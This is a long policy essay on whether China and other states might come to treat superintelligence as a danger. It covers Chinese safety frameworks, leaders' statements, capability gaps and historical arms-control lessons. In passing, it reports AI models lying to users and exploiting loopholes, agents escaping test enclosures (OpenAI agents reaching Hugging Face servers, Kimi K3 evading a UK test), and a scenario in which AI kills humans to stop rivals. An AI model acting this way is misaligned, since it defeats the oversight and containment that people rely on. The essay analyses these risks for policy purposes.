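# Can persuasion or coercion bring China and other states to treat superintelligence as a danger?

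## Why one country's caution is not enough

Superintelligence, or artificial superintelligence (ASI), means AI far more capable than humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. Nobody has built it, but several leading AI companies say they want to. Many researchers, including some who run those companies, think it could cause human extinction. A government that shares this fear can ban the work within its borders, but developers in other countries could continue. China is the country people usually have in mind, because its developers come closest to matching American ones. Whether governments outside the United States come to see superintelligence as a danger, and act on it, therefore matters about as much as what Washington does.

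*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) distinguishes artificial superintelligence (ASI) from artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would do most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent people. A superintelligence might be as far above people in intelligence as people are above frogs or fieldmice. Since September 2026, the Trump administration has also used the phrase "super intelligence" (SI) to mean AI in general.

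### Loss of control

Loss of control is a situation in which humans can no longer correct or stop an AI system that acts against their interests. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) presents one case for expecting it. The paper comes from a team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research group that has long warned about superintelligence. Its argument starts from the fact that developers train today's models rather than writing their behaviour line by line. An automated process adjusts hundreds of billions of numbers, sometimes trillions, until the system performs well. Nobody can tell from those numbers why the system made a particular choice, or how it will act in a situation unlike its training, and nobody can give it a goal by editing them.

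When the MIRI team wrote, developers were also failing at easier versions of the problem. Despite the developers' best efforts, their models lied to users and exploited loopholes in their assignments. A far more capable system whose goals did not include human survival might kill people deliberately, for example to stop them from building a rival AI, or as a side effect of pursuing something else. The team worries that humanity could not recover from such a failure and try again.

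How fast such a system might arrive is a separate dispute. AI already does much of the engineering that goes into new AI, and if each generation speeds up work on the next, the result could be what researchers call an intelligence explosion. The philosopher David Thorstad rejects that hypothesis in a paper that Rendall and colleagues rank among the strongest sceptical ones. The political scientist James Fearon and the defence analyst Paul Scharre make the more practical point that even brilliant ideas have to go through procurement and production before they change anything. That is a good reason to expect slower economic and military upheaval, but it does less to address the worry about control, since a slow-moving system can also have the wrong goals.

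Experts' estimates of the risk vary widely. In a 2023 survey that Scher and colleagues cite, 38% of responding AI researchers gave at least a 10% chance to an "extremely bad" outcome such as extinction if AI comes to outperform humans at every task. Yoshua Bengio, the most cited living scientist, put the chance of a catastrophic outcome at 20% that year, and Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, has put the chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe at 10 to 25%. These are personal guesses about something that has never happened. The MIRI team puts the risk much higher than 10%, but 10% is enough for its policy argument, because nuclear plant regulators already impose strict rules against risks hundreds of times less likely.

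### Why a halt has to be international

If a superintelligence escapes human control, the harm will spread beyond the country that built it. Everyone's safety therefore depends on the least cautious developer able to build one. A country that stops alone leaves developers elsewhere free to continue, so it gains only a delay roughly as long as its lead. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both halted but nobody enforced the halt on the rest of the world, the next developer would catch up in perhaps a couple of years.

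The argument applies more narrowly than people sometimes claim, because most safety rules do not halt AI development. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, a 2025 blog essay, examined the American bills then under discussion, which mostly asked the largest companies to publish safety policies, test for dangerous abilities and report what they found. The essay estimated that this would cost 1 or 2% as much as a training run. If the United States could train a model ten times the size of China's best without such rules, it could train one about 9.8 times the size with them. A country can therefore take many precautions on its own and keep most of its lead. Whether caution achieves anything depends on other countries only when it means stopping or slowing by a lot. Most people who want a pause already accept this. The campaign group Pause AI, for example,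 asks for a treaty that China would sign too.

Others conclude instead that if somebody is going to build superintelligence, the United States had better be first. Rendall and colleagues object that at most one side can win such a race, and it may not be the United States. A race would also push both powers to automate military decisions, and it would feed the fear of a sudden shift in power, which has helped to start wars before. It would also reward cutting corners on safety, which makes loss of control more likely whoever comes first. This last objection seems the strongest, because a lead is worth little to a winner who cannot control what it has built. But it will not persuade a government that thinks loss of control is fantasy, and such a government will see a call for joint restraint as a request to give up a prize.

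### How far behind China is

The length of the delay depends on the gap between American and Chinese models. There are now many estimates of this gap, and most compare closed models, which customers can use only through the developer's service, with open-weight models, which anyone can download. The strongest open-weight models are Chinese, so this comparison roughly measures the gap between the countries.

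On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured its lag as the time since a publicly available closed model first scored as high on an index that combines many tests. The lag was 93 days, up from 64 on November 4, when Moonshot released the weights. Neither model had changed in those 29 days. A lag measured this way grows by a day every day until the follower releases something better, and then it drops. In October, when customers could first use Kimi through Moonshot's own service, Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, noted that a related index put it at 55, behind only one model in the world, at 58. By December, Anthropic had released a new leading model.

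Other tests show longer gaps. In the October 23 issue of *The Epoch Brief*, a newsletter from the research group Epoch AI, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported that the best open-weight model at cybersecurity, the Chinese GLM-5.3, performed as well as the leading closed models had six to seven months earlier. They cautioned that some of the scores rest on only a few tests. On general ability, Epoch AI found an average lag of four months since January 2026. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and placed it about eight months behind. Epoch AI found that Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months from 2023 to roughly the end of 2025, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months. MIRI's six months was a fair round number in 2025, and a fair range for late 2026 is three to eight months, depending on the test.

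That dependence is large. Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, was 95 days behind at its release by Raschka's method. Yet *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that when British and American government testers gave it hacking tasks in July, it achieved the most serious kind of break-in on none of 41 problems, while the leading models achieved it on 20 on average. The measured gap also depends on whether the test questions are public. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks on the forum LessWrong, found a gap of four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on tests with private ones. Developers can tune a model to questions they have seen, so the estimate from private tests is probably more accurate.

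All of these figures describe released models, and laboratories on both sides may hold better ones back. More important for the argument about a pause, the figures measure how long a follower takes to match capabilities that another developer has already reached. They don't show how long anyone would need to get from there to superintelligence, which Scher and colleagues admit is unclear.

Going first may be much harder than following. It takes compute, the specialised chips and computing power that developers use to train and run AI, and the gap between the United States and China is far wider in compute than in AI capability. According to *The Epoch Brief* of November 11 (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026), 72% of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States since 2022 and about 10% to China. Chinese companies have kept closer than those shares would suggest, partly because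 ideas spread quickly and partly, it seems, through distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a stronger one. If American developers stopped, Chinese companies would lose that help. An American pause might then hold for longer than the six months it takes to catch up, but it would still end at some point unless Chinese developers stopped too.

### Ways to move a government

Suppose a man likes to light bonfires beside a dry hedge that borders both his garden and his neighbour's. The neighbour has several ways to stop him, and governments have the same options with other states.

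Persuasion changes what a government believes about the danger without changing the rewards or penalties it faces. For example, a man who burns garden waste near a hedge might stop when his neighbour shows him how dry it is, because he does not want to lose his house. Bargaining offers a government something it values in return for restraint, as when the neighbour offers to take the man's waste to the dump if he gives up the fires. Coercion uses threatened or actual harm, economic or military, to change what a government does. The neighbour would be coercing the man if she told him he could keep using her driveway only if he stopped the fires.

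In *Arms and Influence* (1966), a study of how states use the power to hurt, the economist Thomas Schelling distinguished two kinds of coercion. Deterrence is a threat meant to stop someone from starting an action. For example, a woman might warn her neighbour that he will lose the use of the driveway the first time he lights a bonfire. Compellence, a term Schelling coined, is a threat meant to make someone stop or reverse what he is already doing. If the bonfire is already burning, she might lock the gate with his car inside until he puts it out.

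Schelling thought that compellence, or making a state change course, was usually harder than deterrence. A deterrent threat can stand for years, and the other side complies by doing nothing, so it can claim that it never meant to act. A compellent threat needs a deadline, and the other side has to give way publicly. It also has to believe that giving way will end the pressure. Chinese companies are already training advanced models, so demanding that they stop is compellence. A warning against a future superintelligence project would be deterrence, provided both governments could agree on where ordinary AI development ends and such a project begins. They may well not agree, because the two kinds of work use the same chips and much of the same research.

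### What counts as taking the risk seriously

A government can treat superintelligence as a risk that requires a response in weaker and stronger ways. It helps to picture them as a ladder with five rungs:

1. Official words. Leaders or state documents name loss of control as a danger.
2. Domestic rules. The state makes its own developers do something about it, such as testing models and reporting accidents. California's SB 53 does some of this at the level of an American state.
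3. Channels between states. Officials meet regularly on the subject, or keep a line open for emergencies.
4. Binding limits. The government accepts a ceiling on what its own developers may build, as part of a deal with other states, and submits to verification, meaning the ways in which one party checks that another is keeping an agreement.
5. Enforcement against others. It uses sanctions, export controls or force to stop countries that have not agreed.

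MIRI's draft agreement would cap AI training and impose sanctions on countries that refuse to join. It would need the United States and China to be on the top two rungs.

Each step up usually requires a government to sacrifice or risk more than the one before, and in a different way. Making statements requires almost no sacrifice. Domestic rules are a small burden, and a government may want them anyway, to prevent fraud or accidents or to keep control of its companies. Talking to a rival reveals some information and brings some back. Binding limits make a government's security depend partly on another state, since a partner that cheats could gain the advantage that the honest side gave up. Enforcement risks conflict with countries that have only declined to sign. A strong state might also try to police others while accepting no limit on itself.

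A state can sincerely accept some limits on a dangerous technology but refuse to go further. India has domestic controls on its nuclear programme and exchanges lists of nuclear sites with Pakistan every January, but it has never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which it considers discriminatory. On AI, several states have given assurances that humans will keep control of nuclear launch decisions. Rendall and colleagues doubt that every nuclear power would keep such a promise, especially a weaker one that was falling behind.

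Even people who are fully convinced that superintelligence is dangerous may not stop building it. In 2015 Sam Altman called it "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity", and he now runs OpenAI, one of the companies trying to build it. Elon Musk has given similar warnings and has indicated that he takes part because it would happen without him. Scher and colleagues call this a collective action problem: each party might prefer that everyone stop, but none gains by stopping alone. A government in that position needs some assurance that the others will stop too, not further warnings. Conversely, a government that thinks extinction far-fetched might still agree to a halt because it fears mass unemployment, terrorists with AI-designed weapons, or what a rival's army would do with the technology.

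## What China's leaders already say and do about AI escaping control

The Chinese government already accepts more of the argument that AI could escape human control than many people in the West assume. Chinese officials have written about the danger since 2024, and in November 2026 a writer in the Communist Party's theory journal warned that AI might threaten human survival. The government's actions to address the danger have been much more modest.

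The official texts differ in weight. Laws and formal regulations bind companies. Guidelines and technical standards mostly advise them, although a company that needs the regulator's approval to release a chatbot to the public has good reason to follow them. A speech by Xi Jinping, who leads both the Party and the state, has no legal force, but officials at every level treat it as an instruction about what to work on.

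### The safety frameworks

TC260, the national committee that writes China's cybersecurity standards, published its *AI Safety Governance Framework Version 1.0* on September 9, 2024, under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator. The committee wrote that nobody could rule out a future AI that obtained outside resources on its own, copied itself, became self-aware and sought power, and so competed with humans for control. According to Reuters, in The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), this was the first Chinese framework with an explicit loss-of-control scenario.

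In September 2025 the committee published version 2.0, which describes more specifically how this might happen. AI could make a sudden and unexpectedly large "leap" in intelligence, and only then start acquiring resources, copying itself and seeking power. The committee also added "trusted application, preventing loss of control" to the framework's governing principles. This is probably the more important change, because a principle is supposed to shape the rest of the document, whereas listing a scenario as a risk doesn't require anyone to act. Wang Yingchun, a researcher at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, called it a "major leap" in a commentary on the CAC's website. According to China Daily, he said the framework was meant to protect national security, social stability and the long-term survival of humanity.

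Neither version is legally binding, but both show what well-placed people think. Matt Sheehan and Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, call TC260 China's most influential AI standards body and see a growing concern over loss of control in version 2.0 (*How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, 2025). But they describe the framework as the view of technical experts and policy advisers, which the Party's top leaders may not share. The newsletter Geopolitechs adds that the CAC uses the committee's yearly updates to keep its influence over the subject (*China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*). Companies can therefore read each version as a hint of what the regulator may demand later.

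### Rules for AI agents

In May 2026 the CAC and other bodies issued guidelines on AI agents, which are systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision. According to The Straits Times, the guidelines tell developers to get better at detecting improper behaviour by an agent, intervening in it, blocking it and recovering from it. They also call for users to keep the final say over an agent's decisions. The regulators named "operational loss of control" as a security risk, alongside poisoned training data, manipulated algorithms and software flaws.

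This probably refers to smaller failures than the runaway AI the frameworks describe, such as an agent deleting a company's records or spending a customer's money. The precautions are similar, though. A developer that can detect a misbehaving agent, interrupt it and undo the damage has some of what it would need against a more dangerous system, at least until the system is capable enough to evade these precautions.

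Guidelines of this kind rank below laws and don't usually carry penalties of their own. China does have one binding law that deals with AI safety by name, a revised Cybersecurity Law that came into force on January 1, 2026. A commentary on the state news site Guangming Online, *AI越“聪明”，网络安全越要“在线”* (2026), describes the law's Article 20 as the first to turn the national AI strategy into law. Article 20 covers both AI development and AI safety, and encourages the use of AI to manage AI's risks, but it isn't a rule about superintelligence. A broader AI law is still only planned, though Sun Xiaobo, the senior Foreign Ministry official for AI, told a United Nations meeting in August that China was speeding up its research into one.

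China's standards let developers commission outside safety assessments, and they leave room for outside researchers to test and audit open models. China has not proposed the independent monitors inside AI companies that Anthropic has advocated.

### Xi's speech in Shanghai

Xi addressed the subject himself on July 17, 2026, when he opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai with the speech *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System for Global AI Governance* (2026). In the first of his four points, on growth, he urged countries to seize a historic opportunity. In the second, he called for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response, so that AI would "always remain under human control". Near the end, he said that the faster the technology advances, the more promptly governments must complete their measures against loss of control.

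He also compared AI to a *qianlima*, the horse of Chinese legend that can run a thousand *li* in a day, and said China wanted it to run both fast and steadily. In the same paragraph as the remark on human control, he asked countries to oppose those who stretch the idea of national security and put their own security above everyone else's. He named nobody, but Chinese officials regularly say this about American export controls. Xi did not mention human extinction or suggest that anyone should slow down.

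The speech does not bind companies, but it quickly affected the bureaucracy. On September 14, TC260 published version 3.0 of its framework. Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) reports that the drafters' guiding principle was "strengthen risk awareness, ensure safety and controllability", which is the heading of Xi's second point. According to China National Radio's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), the new version grades risks and matches precautions to the grade. Companies are to test their own systems, third parties to check the results, and regulators to carry out spot checks. Wang Zhiwei, an official at a technical centre of the CAC, admitted that there was still no regular professional testing for poisoned training data, back doors in open-source components or the strength of safety guardrails, and that such testing was urgently needed.

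Party writers have also applied the idea of human control to a real case. In July, during a test, OpenAI's agents broke out of their enclosure and into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Zhong Yan (2026) responded on the website of *Qiushi*, the Party's theory journal, with *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* ("Who Takes the Blame If AI Gets Out of Control?"), which opened by saying that what people had long feared had finally happened. Zhong described the philosopher Nick Bostrom's thought experiment about an AI that turns the whole planet into paperclips because nobody gave it any other goal. Zhong then quoted the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, who puts the chance of a complete loss of control at 10 to 20%, and Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, who thinks such fears are overblown. Zhong concluded that more and more people regard the risk as real, but that the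 answer was "by no means" to refuse to develop or use AI. Zhong blamed the incident on American policy for leaving safety too much to the market, and thought European regulation was too strict.

### The security minister's list

Chen Yixin runs the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence agency. On September 13, 2026, he published a signed essay on AI in *China Cyberspace* magazine. The financial site JRJ's *中国国家安全部部长：人工智能发展带来六大风险挑战* (2026) reproduces much of it. Chen listed six risks, starting with political security. He wrote that hostile forces were using deepfakes and automated accounts to produce political rumours cheaply and in bulk, and that this directly threatened China's political system and ideology.

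Chen listed cyberattacks second. He named two American models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, as signs of an era in which AI finds software flaws on an industrial scale and fights other AI. He then listed foreign spying and careless leaks of Chinese data, American control of chips and standards, and the strain on social order from opaque algorithms and automated decisions for which nobody is clearly responsible. His last risk was AI in warfare, and his example was the fighting between the United States, Israel and Iran.

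The Bloomberg columnist Catherine Thorbecke observed in *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026) that Chen did not mention human extinction. The omission was conspicuous because the heads of several American AI companies had called for a slowdown only days before. Halter (2026), in *La grande peur de Xi face à l'IA*, concludes that the Party worries mainly about AI's effect on its own hold on politics. Chen's remedy was tighter Party control and more government oversight of AI, according to The News International's *China's spy chief reveals growing fears over AI's impact on communist party* (2026).

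The omission has limited significance, because a minister responsible for spies and subversion will naturally write about them. An American counterpart might well produce a similar list. The essay is good evidence of what the security services spend their time on, but weaker evidence of what Xi believes about extinction. Like the speech, it places no duties on anyone.

### The *Qiushi* essay

*Qiushi* ("Seeking Truth") is a journal of the Party's Central Committee, and officials read it to learn the leadership's thinking. Its issue of November 16, 2026, contained the strongest passage so far on AI escaping control. Qing Yuan (2026), in *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* ("How to Meet the Practical Challenges of Global AI Governance"), wrote that the most advanced models already show signs of breaking free of human constraints, and that during an intelligence explosion AI might develop goals that differ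 from what humans expect and might even threaten human survival. Qing added that no single country could manage such risks alone. American researchers who want a halt make the same argument.

*Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that some Chinese readers take the key phrase, *zhineng baofa*, more loosely, as an "intelligence burst", which could mean no more than rapid progress. But the stronger translation fits Qing's essay better, because Qing also described AI as a technology that can improve itself and wrote that advanced agents already show signs of continual self-evolution.

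Sheehan called the passage the strongest language on existential risk ever to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. jacquesthibs reports that others read it as the journal's own view, see no change of policy, and note that it does not call for slowing down. The passage was certainly deliberate, since the journal's website republished the part of the essay about challenges on November 27, as *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战* (2026), with the sentence on human survival intact. Editors at a Central Committee journal would hardly repeat a line that their superiors disliked.

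Still, Qing's proposals support the cautious reading. They include better tools for detecting risks, room for industry to experiment, red lines that the essay does not specify, and computing power and training for poorer countries. Because rival powers distrust each other, Qing wanted them to begin with the least sensitive subjects, such as climate warnings, public health and disaster relief, and build trust from there. Qing listed military AI and joint risk assessment among the areas where distrust makes cooperation difficult. If the sentence on human survival is meant literally, very little here would reduce the danger soon. Qing did not propose limits on training AI models or a slower pace of development.

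The essay may matter most by making it easier for other people in China to discuss the danger. Some Chinese scientists had been warning about extinction for years, and they can now quote *Qiushi*. An official who raises the subject in a meeting is probably less likely to sound eccentric or seem to be repeating American views.

### Where the Party's fears and the fear of superintelligence meet

Chen mostly fears people using AI against China, whereas the danger of superintelligence is that nobody controls the AI. A government can take the first danger very seriously and hardly think about the second, though the two partly overlap.

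The dangers of hostile use and of AI escaping control overlap most in cybersecurity. A model that finds software flaws in bulk is dangerous to China whether an American agency uses it or it acts on its own, as OpenAI's agents did in July. Better-defended power grids and networks would help in both cases. The agent rules are another example. Chen complained that outsiders could take over the permissions of popular open-source agents, nicknamed "lobsters", and control a user's device. A regulator that makes developers fix this will also learn something about stopping an agent that nobody has hijacked.

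The Party's attachment to power might also help. The Party allows no rival centre of authority in China, and if humans cannot correct an AI, neither can the Party. This argument might persuade Beijing more than an appeal to the interests of humanity as a whole.

In other respects the fears lead to different policies. Labelling deepfakes and removing rumours would do nothing about a superintelligence. Fear of American models can even make the larger danger worse, since one obvious response to Mythos is to build a Chinese equivalent. Eric Xu, the rotating chairman of the technology company Huawei, drew a similar conclusion in the autumn. *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that he wondered whether Chinese AI was advanced enough to encounter the risks that American companies were debating, and said that Chinese developers "may need to speed up their pace". He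 may have underestimated Chinese models. In August, according to The Straits Times, Moonshot's model Kimi K3 had got around the enclosure in which the British AI Security Institute was testing it.

*China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) describes how China's leaders have alternated between emphasizing control and growth since 2017, depending on how strong they think the country's technology and economy are. If the pattern holds, leaders who think China is far behind are likely to put growth first, regardless of what their theory journal has published about extinction.

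### Is China racing to superintelligence?

In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2026) and related work with colleagues, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, argues that there is little evidence that the Chinese state is pushing to build superintelligence. This challenges a common American argument against slowing down, which is that China is racing to build superintelligence and would take the lead. He argues that the story of a race comes mainly from American companies, officials and commentators with ties to them.

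Rendall and colleagues, citing Ó hÉigeartaigh, conclude that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence", but they worry that American talk of a race could provoke one. Donald Trump has declared, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", and in 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI.

The Chinese government's actions mostly fit this view. Its largest recent AI policy, "AI+", aims to put AI into manufacturing, science and many other fields. In Thompson (2026), *How China Thinks About AI*, a collection of interviews, Sheehan says that Xi regards AI as an enabler of a huge number of industries. American officials and companies tend to ask whether each new result means that AGI is close, but Sheehan thinks China's leaders don't start from that question. But he also says that AI is now by far the technology they care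 about most. The evidence therefore doesn't show indifference, and a government that cares this much about AI could change its goal quickly.

Some signs suggest that the goal is already widening. In 2017, readers could safely take Beijing's term *tongyong rengong zhineng* to mean general-purpose AI. Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab points out in ChinaTalk's *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement* that this reading is no longer safe. The new Five-Year Plan, which sets national priorities to 2030, uses the term separately from general-purpose large models, so it apparently means AGI.

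Chinese companies are much more open about their ambitions. DeepSeek and Moonshot both say AGI is their goal, and DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, was firmly committed to it in a leaked transcript of a closed investor meeting in May 2026. Zhipu, which also trains leading models, wants its next one to be "fully self-training". Tencent's chief AI scientist has called recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI, "a very plain idea". Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute, an American think tank, told Thompson that Chinese firms take AGI and self-improvement more seriously than most people believe, though he called himself an outlier.

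Qian finds that Chinese scientists tend to expect AGI to come gradually, through robots and contact with the physical world, while people in Silicon Valley expect a sudden intelligence explosion inside data centres. She suspects that each country favours the route that suits its resources, since China is strong in manufacturing but short of chips. jacquesthibs has the impression that Chinese companies are becoming "AGI-pilled but not ASI-pilled", meaning that they believe in human-level AI but don't think much about what comes after it. If that is right, their work on self-improving systems could produce a superintelligence even if they never decided to build one.

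Some Chinese AI developers feel that they are in a race, but not necessarily one between countries. Liu Shengyu, who writes low-level code at DeepSeek, published a widely read post in September in which he predicted that AI would match him at his own speciality within a year. *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026) translates his explanation for continuing the work. If he slowed down, he wrote, other companies would build the same models and end his career anyway, so he had "no choice but to join the cruel arms race". He also wrote that he did not trust Anthropic or OpenAI to share the most advanced AI with everyone. Scher and colleagues describe the same trap for states.

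Ó hÉigeartaigh's case is therefore stronger for the Chinese state than for Chinese companies, but this difference matters less for a pause than it might seem. Chorzempa says the Chinese labs see themselves as fast followers, who let the Americans deal with the hard problems of alignment and security and then use the results. A follower can reach dangerous AI some months after the leader without racing. It may also be less prepared when it gets there if it is counting on the leader to have solved the safety problem by then.

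### Where China stands on the ladder

China is on the first of the five rungs, official words. Xi has spoken about loss of control, the standards committee has described how it might happen, and a writer in the Central Committee's journal has connected it to human survival. Other statements weaken these, though Beijing can believe in the danger and still distrust the people who warn about it. Chinese officials dismissed the American warnings of September as "fearmongering", and the state newspaper *Global Times* called Anthropic's proposal to slow down a Cold War tactic.

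China is about halfway on the second rung, domestic rules. The Cybersecurity Law is binding but general. The agent guidelines are more specific but lack the force of law, and the frameworks only give advice. None of these requires developers to prove that they can control a new model before training or releasing it. Chinese regulators already decide which chatbots the public may use, so they could start testing for loss of control fairly quickly if Xi wanted them to.

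China has also started on the third rung, through its 2026 talks with the United States. It has not reached the fourth, because no Chinese leader has offered to cap what Chinese companies may build or to let foreigners check, and Qing defended each state's right to choose its own way of governing AI. Before accepting such limits, China's leaders would have to decide that superintelligence is near enough to justify holding back the technology they care about most, and they would need some assurance that the United States was holding back too. The fifth rung, enforcement against others, is further away still. China's leaders have spent years condemning the United States for withholding chips from China, which is the most familiar way to enforce a limit on AI.

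## How warnings and evidence change a government's mind

Persuasion is easy to try because it requires neither sanctions nor concessions. But to change policy, a warning must reach people who can decide and come from someone they trust. Those people must also see the danger as their responsibility and have a response they can accept. Scientists warning about nuclear weapons spent decades trying to meet these conditions, and warnings about superintelligence are now failing to meet some of the same ones.

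### Where warnings fail

Governments receive many warnings, and staff keep most of them from reaching leaders. In 1939 the physicist Leo Szilard wanted to tell President Roosevelt that Germany might build an atomic bomb. Few people in Washington had heard of Szilard, so he asked Albert Einstein to sign a letter to the president. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review of the lessons that AI researchers have drawn from those years, describes how Szilard also tried to persuade other physicists to keep fission research secret. In China, much of the advice that reaches the leadership comes through internal reports from institutes it already relies on, which gives Chinese scientists at those institutes a route that foreigners don't have.

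Access doesn't help if the leader distrusts the messenger. In May 1944 Niels Bohr, one of the founders of atomic physics, met Winston Churchill and urged him to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb before anyone used it, in the hope of avoiding an arms race. Churchill disliked both Bohr and the idea. That September he and Roosevelt agreed to have Bohr investigated in case he was leaking secrets to the Russians.

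The danger also has to resemble something officials already deal with. Rendall and colleagues think policymakers are likely to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction because they have no experience of it. Chen Yixin's list of AI risks fits this pattern, since it included spies and cyberattacks but not extinction.

A leader who accepts the danger still needs a way to respond without giving up too much. In 1987 governments agreed in Montreal to cut production of the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, and both the United States and the Soviet Union signed. The science was good, but it also helped that chemical companies expected to sell substitutes. Advanced AI has no obvious substitute. A government that halted its development would give up economic growth and military power it was counting on, before anyone had seen the disaster it was trying to prevent.

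### Why great powers rarely act for humanity

Scholars of international relations call it securitisation when leaders persuade an audience that something threatens its survival and so justifies measures that would normally be unacceptable. Macrosecuritisation is the same process on a larger scale, in which great powers come to accept that something threatens all humanity and justifies such measures. If they came to see superintelligence this way, a halt would be much easier to negotiate.

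The political scientist Nathan Sears studied why states so seldom treat a danger as a threat to all humanity, a step known as macrosecuritisation. His dissertation, whose abstract appears in the memorial post *Nathan A. Sears (1987–2023)*, starts from the fact that nobody has the authority to speak for humanity, which leaves the decision to the great powers. Their leaders hear two competing accounts of the same danger. In one, it threatens everyone and the powers should deal with it together. In the other, the danger is what a rival might do with the technology, and the nation must get it first. Sears thought macrosecuritisation failed when leaders accepted the second account and feared "the Other" more than the threat itself.

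He proposed three influences on which account wins: the stability of the balance of power, the strength of the domestic groups promoting each account and what they stand to gain, and the beliefs of political leaders. His cases were the 1942–1946 attempt to put atomic energy under international control, the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, and AI since 2014.

By these standards, conditions for AI are poor. China's rise makes the balance of power unstable. Companies and security agencies in both countries can win money and influence by promoting the national account, while the people who promote the other account are mostly academics and campaigners. Only leaders' beliefs could change quickly, which is one reason so many people are interested in the private opinions of Xi and Trump.

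The political scientist Matthew Rendall argues that most people recognised the danger of the atomic bomb only after it had become very hard to give up (*Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in*, 2026, summarised in *My new article on how x-risky technology gets locked in*). When physicists invented the bomb, people disagreed about whether it endangered humanity. Leading scientists and many politicians wanted international control or even a world government, but Harry Truman was only half persuaded and Stalin apparently never considered it. By the time most people saw the danger, armies, alliances and defence plans depended on the bomb. This is an example of the Collingridge dilemma, in which a technology is easiest to control when people know least about its effects.

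Rendall also explains why recognising the danger didn't help much afterwards. People widely believe that nuclear weapons make major wars rarer, but when deterrence eventually fails, the war will be far worse. The risk looks small in any one year, so each generation of leaders has a reason to leave it to the next. Cold War surveys found that many Americans thought nuclear war could well kill them, yet few called it one of the country's biggest problems. They thought it was far in the future and felt they could do nothing about it.

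Rendall doubts that superintelligence is different in that the danger would be over once developers had either succeeded or failed in controlling it. Making AI safe may be a long and messy process, and success at one time may not last. He borrows an image from Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, in which AI companies climb in the dark. The companies earn five times as much at each step, so they are always tempted to take one more, but the last step kills everyone and nobody knows which one it is.

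Sears's general theory rests on only three cases, one of them unfinished, and it may overstate what restraint requires. The United States and the Soviet Union never treated the bomb as a common enemy, but they still banned most nuclear tests in 1963, agreed in 1968 to stop its spread and limited their missiles in 1972, largely because each agreement suited them both. Modest restraint may therefore be possible without macrosecuritisation, though a lasting ban on superintelligence probably requires something close to it.

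Hobson and Corry (2023), in *Existential security*, a response to Sears, also question macrosecuritisation as a goal, asking whether it would safeguard humanity or globalise power. A Chinese official could fairly ask the same about an American plan to protect humanity that needs exceptional measures against Chinese companies. Lewis-Jones (2025), in *Addressing humanity's failure to establish existential security*, identifies national identity as another obstacle. States want a stable sense of who they are as well as physical safety, and nuclear weapons have become part of that identity for the states that have them. If China's leaders come to regard leadership in AI as part of the nation's revival, they will have reasons of pride as well as interest to resist evidence of danger.

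### What Pugwash did and didn't change

The Pugwash Conferences began in 1957 as meetings of scientists from both sides of the Cold War. They are the best-known example of Track 2 dialogue, in which experts from different countries talk without formally representing their governments. Historians most often credit them with contributing to the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972, in which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to build almost no defences against each other's missiles.

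That treaty depended on the counterintuitive idea that a defence can speed up an arms race. If one side builds a shield, the other may fear losing its ability to retaliate, so it builds more missiles to get through. When American officials put this argument to the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, in 1967, he replied indignantly that defence was moral and attack was not. Five years later his government signed the treaty. In the meantime, American scientists had been making the same argument to Soviet colleagues at Pugwash, some of whom had taken it home to officials.

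The political scientist Matthew Evangelista argued in his book *Unarmed Forces* that these scientists had significantly influenced Soviet policy. This was a bold claim at the time, since officials in both countries tended to treat scientists who worked for peace as amateurs, as a review of the book in *Physics Today* noted. Rani re-examined Evangelista's evidence in *The Pugwash Conferences and the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty* and was more cautious, judging it about equally likely that the scientists' worries had been important in winning over Soviet leaders and that the leaders would have agreed to limits anyway. If the scientists did influence the leaders, they did so by giving them another reason to adopt a policy that already appealed to them.

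One reader complained that this hardly fits with calling Pugwash a big win. Another, who was writing a doctorate on arms control, asked whether the treaty had required the meetings and warned against generalising from a single famous success. Rani replied to the second that the meetings, if they had any effect, were necessary for Soviet negotiators to propose such extensive limits, but not for the treaty itself. Both criticisms are fair. A famous success can show how scientists might influence a government, but not how often they do, and few researchers have evaluated the many obscure Track 2 dialogues.

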